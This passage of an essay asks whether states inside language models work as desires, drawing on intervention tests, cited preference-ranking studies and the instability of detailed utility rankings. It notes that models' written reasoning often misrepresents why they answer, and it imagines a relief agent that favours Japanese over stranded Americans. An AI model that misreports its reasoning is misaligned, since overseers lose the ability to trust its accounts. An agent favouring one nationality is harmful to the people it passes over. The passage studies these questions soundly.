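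To show that the state works as a desire, researchers would have to change it, as they did with the Othello board. If raising the utility of a kayak made a model choose "kayak" on a questionnaire but had no effect on its plans, the state would only be part of how the model answers questionnaires. If the model also began to save money for a kayak, look for sellers, and turn down other purchases, the state would be working as a desire. The researchers would also have to check that they hadn't just made the model believe that kayaks were useful for getting something else it wanted.

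We can't rely on a model's own explanation of its choices. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Chalmers notes that this reasoning often misrepresents why they gave the answer and leaves out important steps.

For now, there is better evidence for models' broad preferences than for their exchange rates. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues found that different models tend to rank saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. In Trhlik and colleagues' own experiment, this broad order largely stayed the same when the task changed, although Claude gave more weight to debts when it was writing for Reddit. It is therefore reasonable to ascribe these preferences to models, at least provisionally, and no principle of charity rules this out. We have much less reason to conclude from the same answers that a model values one nationality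 ten times as much as another, mainly because such detailed rankings are unstable. We would have the same doubts about an equally unstable preference for treating all nationalities alike. But if a relief agent kept sending boats past stranded Americans to reach a smaller number of Japanese people, whatever its role and however clearly we explained the task, we would have to take seriously the possibility that it wanted to favour Japanese people.
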